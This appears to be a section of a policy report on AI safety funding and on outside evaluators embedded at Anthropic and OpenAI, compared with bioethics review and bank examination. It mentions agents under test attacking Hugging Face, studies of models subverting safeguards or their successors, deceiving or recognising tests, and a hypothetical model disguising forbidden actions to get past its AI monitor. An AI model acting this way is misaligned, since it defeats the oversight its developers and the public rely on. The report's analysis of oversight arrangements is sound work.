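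The Center for AI Safety, one of the field's best-known organisations, had received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023. It was still willing to attack Anthropic, in which Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested, just before the listing that would make Anthropic's staff the field's richest potential donors. This is hard to reconcile with a simple story of capture. But the organisers had interests of their own. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, Musk's AI company, which competes with Anthropic. Professors like Pinker and Pearl also had less to lose than a small non-profit hoping for a grant from an Anthropic employee.

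### Fewer funders than early bioethics

Private donors spent perhaps $10–20 million on starting bioethics, mostly in the 1970s, or roughly $60–120 million in today's money. Coefficient alone seems to have spent more than three times that on AI safety in 2025. This money has paid for researchers, fellowships and a group able to investigate OpenAI at short notice, and bioethics had nothing comparable at the same age.

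Early bioethics drew on several separate fortunes and on government. The Rockefellers' money came from oil and the Kennedys' from investments unrelated to transplants or ventilators, so bioethicists could annoy doctors without making their donors poorer. The later genome ethics programme was different, because its budget grew with the science it studied. AI safety donors are in a similar position, except that no law guarantees critics a share of the money.

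Drug companies that funded bioethics usually gave small sums to centres that had other income, and a company could cut off a centre that offended it. AI safety's main funders are not buying approval for a product, and many of them think AI could kill everyone. They are less likely than a drug company to punish a grantee for alarming the public, but more likely to pass over people who disagree with them about what the danger is, or who think that even a safety-minded company should not build AI that could kill everyone.

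When the Hastings Center lost its federal grant, private foundations kept it going. MIRI and LessWrong have also survived without Good Ventures, on reserves and other donors' money. If an AI safety group had to replace Coefficient's funding today, many of the people most willing to help would owe their wealth to AI companies. Older foundations do pay for some criticism of the industry. Gebru started her own research institute in 2021 with $3.7 million, about a tenth of Redwood's latest grant, from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and two other donors.

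## Outside evaluators inside AI companies, 2025 and 2026

In 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an attack that had already happened. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices for weeks or months so the evaluators could find problems earlier. Like members of a hospital ethics committee, these evaluators work inside the institution they review, but they have no legal right to be there.

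### Testing nearly finished models

In 2025 outside evaluators usually tested a model shortly before its release. OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) list a typical group of evaluators for o3, a reasoning model: the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and a security company called Pattern Labs. OpenAI gave them early versions as well as the final candidates. It says the practice began with the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, it asked outside groups to look for scheming, deception and hacking skills, among other things.

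Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why such tests miss a good deal. A company's own staff often use a model long before its public release, and a badly aligned model could do harm during that time, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo wants to do embedded work itself, so it stands to gain from this argument. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under test inside OpenAI, and nobody could have caught them by examining a finished product.

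METR tried some intermediate arrangements in early 2026. For a month, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning before they answer, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose any non-public information. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's index of its reviews.

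Other reviews relied on documents. For one on Claude Opus 4.6, METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from its public risk report. METR also got answers to more than two dozen questions, as its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* explains.

### Six people at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had begun work. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors. It said it would show the evidence to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions.

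The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff have company computers, desks, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. It withholds only a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture (internal design) of its models. Anthropic reasons that a leak of the architecture would be damaging because the evaluators also work with rival companies, and that they seldom need it to judge risk. It can make an exception when they do.

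The worry about leaks is reasonable. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR access key and used a large amount of its credit on publicly available models. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. The six people at Anthropic have to keep their work separate from the rest of METR.

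Anthropic sorts evaluators into three levels. At the lowest level, the company decides what to show them for a narrow study, and they need its approval to publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can make them remove information in certain agreed categories, such as confidential intellectual property. Only METR is at the top level, which has the same publication rights as the middle level but much wider access.

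METR therefore has more freedom than before, but Anthropic has the final say on whether a piece of information falls into one of the categories. METR can then state publicly how much access it had and whether it thought a redaction was justified. Readers would know that something was missing, and perhaps how much it mattered, but not what it was.

Anthropic does not pay METR for this work, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. It does pay another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. 春夏冬 notes that Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither source exists yet. Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could probably take Anthropic's fees and still meet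 this definition because it is so large, while a small non-profit with the same contract might not. The definition therefore favours big firms, even though they may be just as keen to keep a client.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, has narrower access. It received an unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material for a trial review of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks. Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. It could have vetoed the result, which agreed with its own conclusions.

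### Four groups at OpenAI

Sam Altman made a promise like Amodei's on September 12. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a narrower arrangement on November 16. OpenAI chose four organisations and agreed a separate subject with each.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for subversion, in which a model tries to weaken the safeguards on itself or its successors. They will ask whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during the company's own use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and can set its own priorities within that run.

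Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a reviewer whose main readers work for the company it reviews is closer to a consultant than to an auditor.

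Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the clearest terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December studying how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce will have access to a handful of models and selected tests. It can ask for more, but OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays no fee. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

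Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can complain to that committee directly.

Apollo faces a different limit. It cannot publish anything based on a discussion with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

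Critics objected most to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to speak to employees. None could read Slack, the staff messaging system. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

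The history of research ethics gives this objection some weight. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, and an evaluator who could meet only approved staff would be unlikely to meet someone like him. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI chose credible groups and admitted them voluntarily, but he does not think the programme meets Altman's pledge.

### The accord and the state laws

On September 29, 2026, the leading American AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

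OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of keeping the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible. If he is right, a company can satisfy the accord with reviewers it selected, on terms it negotiated.

State laws carry penalties but mostly concern disclosure. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers, a trade news site. California has required published frameworks and incident reports since January 2026, and allows 15 days to report an incident. It also protects whistleblowers.

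Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits will start six years after ChatGPT's release and at least a year after the first embedded evaluators started work.

Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would make the voluntary practice a national requirement. He wants evaluators inside every frontier laboratory, mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a government power to block dangerous training. That power would be close to a research review board's veto, except that government officials would hold it.

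### Beside a review board and an ethics consultant

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Research review board | Hospital ethics consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Anthropic, by contract | OpenAI, which approves each person | The institution, or the owner of a commercial board | The hospital |
| Who pays | METR's own funders | Transluce's own funders; OpenAI covers computing | The institution, or the study's sponsor | The hospital, if anyone |
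| What the reviewer sees | Roughly what the company's risk team sees | A handful of models, selected tests and records | The study plan, consent form and later reports | The patient's record, the staff and often the family |
| Power to stop work | None | None | Can refuse, suspend or end a study | None |
| Right to publish | Yes, apart from agreed categories of information | Yes, after redactions, but nothing on internal-only models | Not normally | No, only a note in the patient's record |
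| Who can remove the reviewer | Anthropic | OpenAI | The institution, though it cannot overrule a refusal | The hospital |

The AI evaluators are much more like ethics consultants than review boards, because they give advice that its recipients may ignore. But they can also tell the public what they find, which neither kind of bioethics reviewer normally can. Limits on publication therefore matter more for METR or Transluce than for a review board, which can stop a dangerous study without telling anyone.

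### A model that gets past its monitor

A hypothetical case shows how the designs differ in practice. Suppose a company plans to release a model in three weeks. The company already uses the model to write software, and a second AI system checks the model's actions and reports anything suspicious. An outside reviewer reads the logs and finds that the model has been disguising forbidden actions as routine maintenance, and that the second system has failed to report most of them.

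At Anthropic, METR's team could report the finding to the company's risk staff the same day. Anthropic would then decide whether to delay the release. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs such decisions, is a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). METR could publish the finding without permission, but Anthropic might make it leave out how the model fooled the monitor, since others could copy the method.

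The public might hear about a warning late. On November 5, METR published a review of the risks from models that Anthropic had on July 15, almost four months earlier. If a warning in the invented case took as long, it would reach the public more than three months after the release. METR's best chance of delaying the release would be to tell Anthropic that it intended to publish quickly.

At OpenAI, Transluce could not publish the result while only the company's staff were using the model. It could take the matter to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI said in 2024 could delay a launch over safety concerns. But the committee would act in private, and if it let the release go ahead, customers would learn of the problem only from a later report. Apollo could publish sooner, unless its evidence came from a conversation that OpenAI refused to confirm.

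State law might also require the company to report the behaviour to the government. California's list of critical safety incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The list excludes behaviour that appears in a test designed to provoke it. The reviewer in the example found the behaviour in ordinary use, so the company might have to report it within 15 days, or within 72 hours in New York if that state treats such cases the same way. The company, not the reviewer, would judge whether the risk was serious enough to report. The report would go to a state office that has no power to block the model's release. An annual audit of the kind Illinois will require would probably come too late to affect the release.

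A research review board that found a comparable fault, such as a drug trial whose safety checks failed to detect serious side effects, could suspend the trial at once. Hospital officials could not restart it without the board's approval, although the public might never hear about it. A hospital ethics consultant could only write a note and try to persuade the doctor.

### What the published findings have changed

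No published review appears to have delayed a release or stopped a training run. The clearest effect so far is on a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, which argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Much of the argument relied on a staff survey with too few participants and poorly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report.

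METR accepted the conclusion anyway because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model could not do the research. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to the review. The review improved the company's reasoning without changing what the company did. Research review boards likewise change studies far more often than they stop them.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed a later Anthropic report on METR's behalf. They worked under older terms that let the company veto or redact anything, but it did neither. According to 春夏冬's summary, they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also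 doubted that the company's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. After reading material that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they judged its monitoring weaker than an outside reader would suppose, and asked it to publish four of the withheld items.

The largest study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). About two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team thought that Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had over the 19 months to October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The team guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

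In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in its private report, where it put its central estimate just under two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because a doubling is close to the point at which Anthropic's policy treats research as dramatically accelerated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya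 Cotra thought the company had crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to produce findings like this one, which nobody outside the company could have reached. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, but he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic could redact any non-public information for this assessment, so the assessment does not show how the narrower October terms will work. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought the report was worth accepting them, and he backed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the redacted material.

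Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic did slow some of their training in 2026 to improve safety. They did so after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. Evaluators may also have influenced decisions privately, and staff who expect an outsider to read their logs may take more care. The public record would not show either effect.

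### Who counts as qualified

Nobody needs a licence to audit a frontier AI model. In 2025, ISACA, a professional association for auditors of computer systems, began offering a certificate in AI auditing, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published requirements for firms that audit how organisations manage AI. Both deal mainly with whether an organisation follows sound procedures, and neither would show that an auditor could tell whether a model was hiding its intentions.

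For now the companies decide who is qualified. Anthropic asks for expertise in testing frontier models, independence, enough access to judge the risks, and freedom to publish. OpenAI can reject individual Transluce staff over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. The evaluators have started to write their own rules. Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The standard lets readers compare how much freedom evaluators had, but not how skilled they were.

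Access does not help evaluators who do not know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A certificate might screen out incompetent firms. Such firms could become a problem once Illinois makes audits compulsory, because companies will then need auditors whether or not they want careful ones, and the cheapest and quickest may do well, as they have in commercial research review.

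If Cotra is right about the science, an examination would be hard to design. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that the companies' claims are too vague for anyone to verify. She would rather evaluators produce new evidence than check off a company's claims. A syllabus written in 2027 would have to include methods that the field might drop a year later, whereas hospital ethics had a body of law to test people on.

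Independence rules could cause a different problem, because strict ones would exclude many of the most capable evaluators. Few people know how to investigate a frontier model, and most of them learned alongside the people they would now investigate. The newsletter writer Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would fail the standards for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Lax rules would leave the public wondering whether friends of a company's staff had written the report on it.

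Cotra's alternative is to judge evaluators by their published work. If they explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can see which of them are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. This would suit critics better than an examination, because a professor with no certificate could still find a mistake in a report. But it only works if evaluators publish their evidence, and METR's biggest report omits its main evidence.

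A narrow certificate could still be useful if it covered only data security, disclosure of conflicts and honest reporting of limits, which an examiner can check without settling any scientific dispute. Whether it shut out critics would depend mostly on who chose among the certificate holders. If companies still chose, they would have one more reason to turn away a critic. If the law instead let a regulator assign any certified evaluator to any company, a critic with the certificate could gain access over the company's objections.

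### What bank examiners have

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that American regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair about access, since both groups work on site and see things the public does not. But Gyges thinks it is badly misleading about authority, because Anthropic can withdraw everything it has given METR.

Bank examiners work for the government. Federal law entitles them to inspect a bank's affairs and makes it a crime to obstruct them. The bank does not choose its examiners and cannot send them away. If they find a dangerous practice, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it, or remove its managers. Banks pay for some of this through compulsory fees. Examiners also apply detailed rules on matters such as how much capital a bank must hold, and many must pass their agency's examination before they can lead an inspection.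 METR has no such rules to apply, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information during the acceleration study.

Legal power does not guarantee good supervision. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Examiners can also become too close to the banks they supervise. In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about how the bank handled conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was why it dismissed her. In 2014 the public heard recordings she had secretly made of some of her meetings.

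She had to record them secretly because bank examinations are confidential. Examiners may not publish what they find, so the public usually learns of a warning only after a bank has failed. METR can publish its conclusions while Anthropic is still making its decisions, as long as Anthropic keeps giving it access.
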